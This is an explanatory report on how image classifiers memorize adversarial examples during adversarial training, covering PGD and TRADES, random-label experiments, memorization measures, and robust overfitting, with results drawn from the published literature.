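# Memorization of adversarial examples during adversarial training

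## What do adversarial training and memorization mean?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. In this report, a classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it gives the right labels to a collection of example images. Adversarial training does the same with images that an algorithm has first altered to cause mistakes.

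Adversarial training works, but the trained networks withstand attacks far better on their training images than on new ones. Late in training, robustness can keep improving on the training images while it declines on new ones, a pattern known as robust overfitting. One explanation is that the network has begun to memorize, fitting particular images by using details found only in those images. If so, adversarial training can correct the failures it trains on without removing the tendency that produced them. This explanation is hard to judge without defining adversarial training and memorization precisely.

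### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for very small changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. The changes were hardly visible, yet they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of quite different pictures "ostrich". Random noise is much less harmful. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable, while far smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

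*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how tiny changes to an image can mislead a network. The network's output depends on thousands of pixel values. Random changes to them mostly cancel out, but changes that all push towards the same wrong answer add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε*mn*. That shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε.

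Any test of robustness needs a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise turn every image uniformly grey. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 of the full range is the smallest step the format can record. A budget of 8/255 allows eight such steps up or down, separately for every colour value of every pixel. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In symbols, the allowed set around an image *x* is

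$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. Most of the experiments on memorization apply this budget to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets that each hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. An attacker on such an image has 3,072 colour values to move.

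### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on. Training of any kind needs a loss, a number that says how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed to minimize the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

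$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *f* with subscript θ for the network, *x* and *y* for a training image and its label, *x′* for the altered image and *L* for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for a network of realistic size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack in many small steps. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats the update

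$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x' + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'), y))\big).$$

The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. With these settings, suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image and 123 at the random start, and the loss keeps rising as the value grows. The attack moves it to 125, then 127, and then holds it at 128, because 129 would exceed the budget.

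PGD adversarial training draws a small batch of images, attacks each one using the network's current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and then discards those images. The weights have changed by the next batch, so the attack targets a slightly different network. When an image is used again, the attack on it starts from a new random point.

The network therefore never trains on a fixed list of adversarial examples that it could memorize. Only the original image and its label stay the same from one pass to the next. To classify a training image correctly under attack, the network has to give the right label throughout the surrounding region, or at least wherever the attack can reach. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a weaker attack that takes a single full-size step. At large budgets, these networks overfitted to the narrow set of altered images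 that the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. PGD from random starts is less predictable because it ends at many different points around an image, although the losses at those points are very similar, even over 100,000 restarts.

Strictly, an altered image is an adversarial example only if the network misclassifies it, but researchers often use the term for any image the attack produces. When they write that a network "fits" or "memorizes" adversarial examples, they mean that it now classifies the attack's output correctly.

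TRADES, the other standard method, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that an attack can push them across. TRADES has a separate term for each part:

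$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of class probabilities differs from another, and β sets the weight of the second term. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61%.

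PGD adversarial training applies the label to the altered image, and the clean image does not appear in its loss. TRADES applies the label only to the clean image, and its second term penalizes any difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images, whether or not the clean prediction is correct. A network can therefore lower the TRADES loss by first fitting the clean images and then making its predictions around them more stable, while the PGD objective has no such intermediate stage.

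### Accuracy and the features behind it

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under one. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A reported figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

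Both accuracies can refer to training images or to test images, which the network has not trained on. The difference is large. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, report these figures for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean, training | Robust, training | Clean, test | Robust, test |
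|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | over 99% | 85% | 57% | 22% |
| WideResNet28-10 (larger) | 100% | 99% | about 59% | about 24% |

The larger network withstands the attack on nearly every training image and on fewer than one new image in four.

What a network relies on to recognize a class also affects how it fares under attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero. It is a robust feature if the correlation stays positive when an attacker alters each image in the most damaging way:

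$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this condition is a non-robust feature. The shape of an animal's ears might survive a small perturbation. A faint regularity in the pixels, too weak for a human to notice, might predict the class just as well until an attacker reverses it.

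Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such faint patterns carry information. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a human, the pictures look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. A little of this accuracy could have come from robust features, since the alterations may have added faint traces of them. In a second version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the true class, so a network that relied on what is visible in the pictures would choose the wrong class at test time. Accuracy was still 43.7%. I think the second result is stronger evidence, because robust features could only have lowered it. Ilyas and colleagues do not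 claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite constructed ones that exploit no useful feature.

### Two senses of memorization

A network that fits those relabelled pictures also succeeds on new images, which shows that it has learned a pattern rather than just memorized the pictures. Truly random labels leave no pattern to learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained several standard networks, without adversarial attacks or retuning the training procedure. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network fitted about 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

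Memorization in this sense means fitting labels that carry no pattern. Fitting them shows that the network and its training procedure can store an arbitrary answer for every image, but it does not show which images a network memorizes when the labels are real. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that definitions of memorization are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and that many papers use the word simply to mean learning or fitting.

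Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied a definition for single images. It compares networks trained with an image to networks trained without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

*A* is the training algorithm, *S* is the training set, and *S* with the superscript \\*i* is the same set without image *i*. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 95% of networks classify an image correctly when it was in their training set, but only 20% do when it was not, its memorization value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If the rates are 99% and 97%, the value is only 0.02, because networks can learn to classify the image from the other images. An image that networks get wrong either way also has a value near zero, so a low value does not always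 mean the image is easy.

Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its memorization value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. He also shows that the average value over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, which connects the two senses of memorization. On randomly labelled CIFAR-10, with training accuracy at 100% and test accuracy near 10%, the average value must be about 0.9.

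Measuring every image's memorization value directly would take millions of training runs, since each image needs its own set of networks trained without it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the values for CIFAR-100 from 4,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. Of the 50,000 images, 18,099 had estimated values above 0.25. Images with values near 1 were atypical of their class, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

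A high value does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. Feldman argues that a class contains many rare subgroups, some of which appear only once in the training set. No algorithm can tell from a single image whether it belongs to a rare subgroup that will recur in new data or is a one-off oddity, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both. Feldman and Zhang found support for this in ordinary training. When they removed the CIFAR-100 training images that had the strongest effects on individual test images, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%.

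These values describe clean accuracy under ordinary training. An equivalent for adversarial training would compare how often networks classify an image correctly under attack when trained with and without that image. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on TRADES, estimate that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, which is a serious obstacle to making this comparison. Xu and colleagues instead took memorization values from ordinary training and called a CIFAR-100 image atypical if its value exceeded 0.15, as it does for about 40% of the training set. Other researchers identify hard examples, which are training images whose loss under attack stays high for much of training. An image can be hard without being atypical in Xu and colleagues' sense, and neither label shows that an adversarially trained network has memorized it.

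## Can a network fit adversarial examples whose labels are random?

Ordinary training can bring a network to 100% accuracy on images with random labels. Adversarial training makes the task harder, because the network also has to give the arbitrary label to every altered image within the perturbation budget. Two similar cat images may be labelled "truck" and "frog", and the network then needs a boundary between them that doesn't cross the region of allowed alterations around either one. Dong and colleagues found that networks can do this when trained with TRADES, but that the same networks fail with PGD adversarial training.

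### The random-label experiment

Dong and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with every label replaced by a random draw from the ten classes. Both training methods used a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and neither used regularizers, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

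With true labels, PGD adversarial training and TRADES both brought clean and robust training accuracy close to 100%. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD adversarial training never converged. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a dataset of house-number photographs), with two other network designs, and under a budget that limits the total size of the change to an image rather than the change to each colour value. On SVHN, TRADES converged but did not reach 100%.

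These are the TRADES results on CIFAR-10, in percent, with several combinations of regularizers:

| Labels | Regularizers | Clean, training | Robust, training | Clean, test | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73 | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 |
| True | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.50 | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 |
| Random | None | 99.80 | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.84 | 99.53 | 10.13 | 0.23 |
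| Random | Dropout | 99.15 | 92.23 | 9.04 | 0.17 |
| Random | Augmentation | 99.36 | 86.10 | 9.71 | 0.24 |
| Random | Augmentation and weight decay | 99.25 | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 |

The unregularized networks have almost the same training accuracy whether the labels are true or random. On the 10,000 test images, the random-label network is at chance without an attack, with about 980 correct, and the attack leaves only about 15 of those correct (0.15%). A network that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. The random-label network's predictions are stable around the images it trained on but not around new ones, so it has memorized its resistance to attack for each training image.

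A network can therefore reach low robust training error without learning anything that helps it classify new images or withstand attacks on them. The figures come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack might fool the network on more of the training images. But the gap between 99.55% and 0.15% under the same attack is too large for that to matter much.

Dong and colleagues conclude that regularizers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorize adversarial examples. This holds for clean accuracy, which stays above 99% in every run, but less well for robust accuracy. Combining augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered robust training accuracy by 30 percentage points on random labels, but by only about two points on true labels. Regularizers still cannot be the main reason that networks generalize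 from true labels, since the true-label network trained without them reached 37.47% robust accuracy on test images.

Dong and colleagues also tried randomizing only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, until PGD adversarial training stopped converging at 80%. In these runs, test accuracy peaked before the networks fitted the wrong labels. The networks first learned patterns common to many images and memorized the exceptions later, as they do in ordinary training.

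### Why PGD adversarial training fails

Of the simpler remedies Dong and colleagues tried, only a smaller perturbation budget helped. PGD adversarial training could fit random labels at a budget of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. Larger networks, a weaker one-step attack, other optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) and different learning rates did not help.

TRADES lets a network fit the clean images first, and this happened in the random-label runs. During the first 25 epochs (passes through the training set), clean training accuracy started to rise but robust accuracy did not. PGD adversarial training has no such first stage, and Dong and colleagues argue that its early gradients are too unstable to learn from.

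Their theorem compares the gradients at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Let *J* be the inner maximum in the PGD objective, the loss on the worst altered image. The theorem assumes that when an image moves by some distance, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most *K* times that distance. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_2)\|_2 \le \|\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_1}(x),y) - \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_2}(x),y)\|_2 + 2\varepsilon K.$$

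At both θ₁ and θ₂, the attacked image lies within ε of the clean one, so the adversarial gradient differs from the clean gradient by at most ε*K*. Adding these two differences to the difference between the clean gradients gives the bound.

The extra term matters because gradient descent works best when the gradient changes little over a small step. In a large network, the clean gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ are nearly equal when θ₁ and θ₂ are close, but 2ε*K* does not shrink as they get closer. A tiny update to the weights can change which altered image is worst, and the gradient can then jump. The term also grows with the budget, which fits the success at a budget of 1/255.

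A bound of this kind allows the gradient to jump but does not show that it jumps. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, with a constant that has no known relation to *K*, so the theorem alone cannot explain why one method succeeds and the other fails. To measure the change directly, they moved the weights of an untrained network a short way in a random direction, attacked the images again and recomputed the gradient. The PGD gradient changed abruptly even for very small moves, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more smoothly. During PGD adversarial training, the gradients on the same data also pointed in less similar directions from one epoch to the next. In TRADES, the term that penalizes changes of prediction under attack initially had a much smaller gradient than the clean loss, so the clean loss dominated the early updates.

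PGD adversarial training can still converge despite this instability when the labels are true, presumably because images of the same class push the weights in similar directions. Dong and colleagues trained networks with 80% random labels and compared the gradients from 100 correctly labelled images with those from 100 wrongly labelled ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helped the network learn the real classes. In PGD adversarial training, the two sets had gradients of almost the same size, and Dong and colleagues think the unstable gradients from the wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones. Training can also fail on true labels if the perturbation budget is large enough. At 64/255, PGD adversarial training could not converge, while TRADES reached a training accuracy of about 50%.

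If the trouble lies in the early gradients, then a gentler start should cure it. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing the clean loss into the PGD objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ (1-\gamma)\, L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \gamma \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) \Big\}$$

They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so that training began on clean images and ended on attacked ones, with exactly the objective of PGD adversarial training. With this schedule, the network fitted the random labels.

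### Optimization or capacity

TRADES and the gradual schedule both fit random labels in networks where PGD adversarial training fails, so these networks have enough capacity to fit the labels. PGD adversarial training fails because its optimization, starting from random weights, does not reach a solution that the network could represent. This failure is not a safeguard against memorization, since a small change to the schedule removes it.

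Fitting labels robustly takes more capacity than fitting them on clean images alone. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) worked out how many parameters a network needs to fit any labelling, including a random one, of *N* points together with a ball around each point. The number depends on a ratio ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. If ρ is above 1, some balls with different labels overlap and no network can fit them.

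Without the balls, on the order of √*N* parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With them, the same number is enough if ρ is at most 1/(5*N*√*d*), where *d* is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about one in 14 million, far below the budgets in these experiments. At larger ratios, Kim, Moon and Yun prove that some datasets need a first layer whose width is at least ρ² times the smaller of *N* − 1 and *d*. Their construction uses on the order of *Nd*²ρ⁴ parameters once ρ exceeds 1/(5√*d*). These results concern whether suitable weights exist, and the experiments with PGD adversarial training show that training may not find them.

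### Can a complexity measure detect memorization?

Training accuracy cannot distinguish a network that has memorized random labels from one that has learned real classes. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure, computed from the trained network, that predicts the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. Such measures are usually meant to reflect the network's complexity, on the theory that simpler solutions generalize better. Random-label networks are a good test for them. The unregularized one has a gap of 99.4 percentage points, so a useful measure should give it a higher complexity than a network trained on true labels.

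Dong and colleagues tried four measures. Two add up or multiply the sizes of the weight matrices and adjust for how decisively the network separates the classes. Another measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. These three did not track the gap reliably, and random-label networks could even score as less complex than true-label ones. The fourth, the flatness of the weight loss landscape, did better. It measures how little the adversarial loss changes when the weights move in a random direction. Dong and colleagues call it "more reliable" in the paper, but write in their conference slides that none of the four can adequately explain robust generalization.

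Studies disagree about how well flatness predicts robust generalization. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that flatter networks tend to generalize better under attack, and that flatness declines markedly as robust overfitting sets in. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in eight training choices, such as the training method and the amount of data, and found that flatness measures generally correlate poorly with the robust generalization gap. One common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, had a rank correlation of only −0.07 with the gap, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation, but another flatness measure, computed on adversarial examples, reached 0.59. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the image was more consistent across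 conditions, with a correlation of −0.42, but no measure was accurate in every setting.

Dong and colleagues included networks trained on random labels, while Kim, Park and colleagues varied the training procedure and kept the correct labels. A measure could separate complete memorization from real learning and still be poor at ranking networks that have all learned something real. Ranking such networks is the relevant task for robust overfitting, and the evidence that flatness can do this is mixed.

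### Does adversarial training avoid wrong labels?

The TRADES result seems to conflict with an earlier finding that adversarial training does not fit some wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network reached 100% accuracy on this training set. A network trained adversarially with a perturbation budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels.

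The errors are thus highly selective, but they cover only a small part of the noise. About 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images received random labels. With ten classes, roughly a tenth of these labels were correct by chance, so about 8,100 were wrong. The adversarially trained network still fitted around 7,000 of these wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues also inspected the training errors of adversarially trained networks on the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, which both contain some mislabelled images. Neither PGD adversarial training nor TRADES fitted the mislabelled examples they identified, although ordinary training did. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites other work with similar results, including a method that uses the number of PGD steps to separate correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones.

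A network should be more robust if it doesn't fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for data that fall into small clusters of radius ρ, each with a single true class. Suppose the training set is large enough for every cluster to contain at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits all the training labels then misclassifies that image. Every point in the cluster is within 2ρ of it, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can move any image in the cluster onto it. If the clusters hold a share *c* of all images, the error under attack is at least *c*. This holds however the classifier was trained.

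A network can fit wrong labels and still have a low error when it is not under attack. Sanyal and colleagues made a small dataset from noisy copies of one "0" and one "1" and flipped some of the labels. At one level of image noise, networks that fitted all the flipped labels had a test error close to zero, but their error under attack rose considerably. One network had learned a good boundary by iteration 20, before it fitted the flipped labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted them all, and many more test images were vulnerable to attack.

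Adversarial training skips some unusual images with correct labels as well as mislabeled ones, which Sanyal and colleagues attribute to its inability to tell the two apart. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 image classifier had a clean training accuracy of 99.98% after ordinary training. With the strongest adversarial training they report, this fell to 86.03%, and clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorization values than was typical for their class. But how much a network skips depends on the setting. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks fitted over 99% of the CIFAR-100 training images when no attack was applied.

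The two sets of results are compatible. TRADES can fit almost any labels without regularization, while adversarial training with mostly correct labels tends to leave some of the wrong ones unfitted. Dong and colleagues' runs with augmentation and weight decay support both conclusions. Their network failed under attack on about 30% of the randomly labelled training images but on less than 3% of the correctly labelled ones. Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to fit than correct ones, but a network can still fit most of them.

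### What later work on random labels adds

A network whose predictions are no better than chance may still have learned useful features, the numbers that the main part of the network computes before the last few layers turn them into a label. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels without attacks, but with heavy data augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images). They then tested the features by classifying each test image using the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features.

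On CIFAR-10, this method was 76.2% accurate. Its accuracy was only 12.4% with features learned from random labels without augmentation, and 40.6% with features from an untrained network. The last few layers had memorized the random labels, while the earlier layers had learned features that suit the real classes. Anagnostidis and colleagues think that augmentation produces more variants of the images than the network can memorize separately, so the network has to treat variants of the same image alike. The features it learns for this also help to tell real objects apart.

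Adversarial training also gives a network constantly changing variants of each image, so it might have a similar effect. Dong and colleagues did not test the features of their random-label networks, but they did use weights from adversarial training on random labels as the starting point for training on true labels. With a basic training procedure, the result was worse than starting from random weights. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum, which carries over part of each weight update into the next, the two starting points led to nearly the same test accuracy. Neither outcome suggests that the random-label networks had learned useful features, although a direct test might still find some.

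In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, without attacks and from different initial weights, to examine how memorizing networks behave on new images. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed increasingly. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. The networks trained on random labels needed fewer passes over each image when the training set was larger, so they were not simply storing each image separately. Disagreement on new images might also be a sign of memorization in adversarially trained networks, but Attri and Guth did not study those.

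Random labels can also help measure memorization in a network trained on true ones. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and added a small extra output layer to predict it. Only this layer trained on the random labels, so the rest of the network learned the real classes as usual. If the extra layer can predict the random labels, the network's features must contain enough detail to distinguish individual images. With a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images using their true labels, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed when the network had its initial random weights, so the detail came from training.

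Becker and colleagues then penalized features that allowed the extra layer to succeed. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. It also made the network slightly more robust, raising accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 from 16.6% to 18.0%. On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty lowered test accuracy. They suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image, which agrees with Feldman's argument about rare subgroups.

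This method measures something different from Feldman's memorization value, and the correlation between the two was only 0.08 across the CIFAR-100 training images. The extra layer detects whether the features identify an individual image, but the features may contain that information without the network using it to predict the real label.

Becker and colleagues used only ordinary training, so their results do not show how much an adversarially trained network stores about individual images. The random-label experiments with TRADES do not show this either, because memorization is the only way to fit random labels. A network trained on true labels can withstand attacks on its training images by using patterns common to a class, details of particular images, or both, and we cannot tell which from its robust training accuracy.

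## Which training images does a network fit last, and what happens to test robustness then?

When Dong and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, the networks first learned patterns common to many images and later memorized the exceptions. If the same happens with true labels, late improvement on the training images should improve performance on new images very little. In adversarial training, this late improvement often comes with robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on new images late in training.

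### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They ran PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. These cuts, called learning-rate decay, let a network fit finer detail. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test images (the share misclassified under attack) dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

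The same thing happened on three other datasets. This table gives test error in percent, first at the epoch with the lowest robust error and then averaged over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
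| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

In the first three rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points, so these networks were still getting better at recognizing new images but worse at withstanding attacks on them. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing network, the error fluctuated widely between epochs, and clean error also rose.

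The decline followed the first cut in the learning rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, it began before any cut. A low learning rate may therefore matter more than the cut. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the rate gradually. These made the error curves smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden cut.

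In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling, or at least doesn't rise much, long after a network has fitted its whole training set, so researchers commonly train for as long as they can. This difference seems to depend on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds more severe robust overfitting at the larger ones.

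Excess network size does not explain the decline either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, robust test error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best epoch and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. Networks of every size still got worse with extra training time.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch at which it does best on images held out from training. With 1,000 held-out images, a ResNet-18 (a smaller network than the one in the table) had a robust test error of 46.9%. Rice and colleagues compared this with the usual defences against overfitting, tuning each one and training to the end:

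- Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gave 48.8%.
- Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%.
- A penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 53.0%.
- Weight decay gave 55.2% in one of their tables and 51.4% in another.

Stronger penalties stopped the decline, but only by making the network worse throughout training. Combining these methods with early stopping did not work significantly better than early stopping alone. The one exception was extra data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the error at the best epoch fell to 40.2%. Early stopping was still necessary, because the error varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch.

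Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. Under the same attack, PGD adversarial training had a robust test error of 43.2% at its best epoch, while TRADES had 45.0% at its best epoch and rose to 50.6% with further training. Robust error on the training images was always higher at the best epoch than at the end of training, so some training images remain unfitted when robustness on new images peaks.

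### A score for difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, set out to identify those images. They attacked every training image at every epoch, recorded the loss, and averaged it over the whole of training. An image's difficulty is its rank on this average:

$$d(x) = \Pr\big(\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

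Here $\bar L$ is the average loss under attack and $\tilde x$ is a random training image. The second term handles ties. An image with a higher average loss than 90% of the training set scores 0.9, so the hardest images score close to 1 and the easiest close to 0.

The easiest images of a class look much alike and show its typical features. The hardest are far more varied and often lack those features. Some are ambiguous, and some are mislabelled. The score therefore groups mislabelled images with rare, correctly labelled ones, though Feldman argues that the rare ones can help a network classify similar new images.

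The ranking of images depends little on the network. Scores from a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet-34 differed by 0.03 on average, whereas unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. The attack matters more, as scores under PGD differed from scores on clean images by 0.17, about twice the difference between repeated PGD runs. An image that is easy to classify when clean can therefore be hard to classify under attack.

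Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found similar consistency using a different method. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each of six robust training methods, and examined each network when its robust test accuracy peaked. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images and correctly classified another 21,899, which is more agreement than chance differences between runs could produce.

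The number of images that every network of a given design failed on was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' stable ranking, since a larger network can fit more images in the same order. But it means that whether an image is too hard to learn robustly depends on the network. Lee and Chung also take the smaller number as evidence that corrupted data is not the main reason for these failures, although a larger network may simply be better at memorizing wrong labels.

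### Easy images first, hard images last

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by difficulty, with scores from 0 to 0.1 in the easiest group and from 0.9 to 1 in the hardest. They trained a ResNet-18 on all the images with PGD adversarial training for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. They tracked the average loss of four of the groups.

Early in training, loss fell much faster on the easiest group of training images than on the others. Late in training, the two harder groups, including the hardest tenth, improved fastest, while robust test error rose.

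Part of this result follows from the definition of the score. Hard images are those with a high loss averaged over training, so if the network fits them at all, it probably does so late. By then, the easiest images also have little loss left to reduce. The result is informative because it shows that robustness on new images declines while the network's remaining progress comes mostly from hard images.

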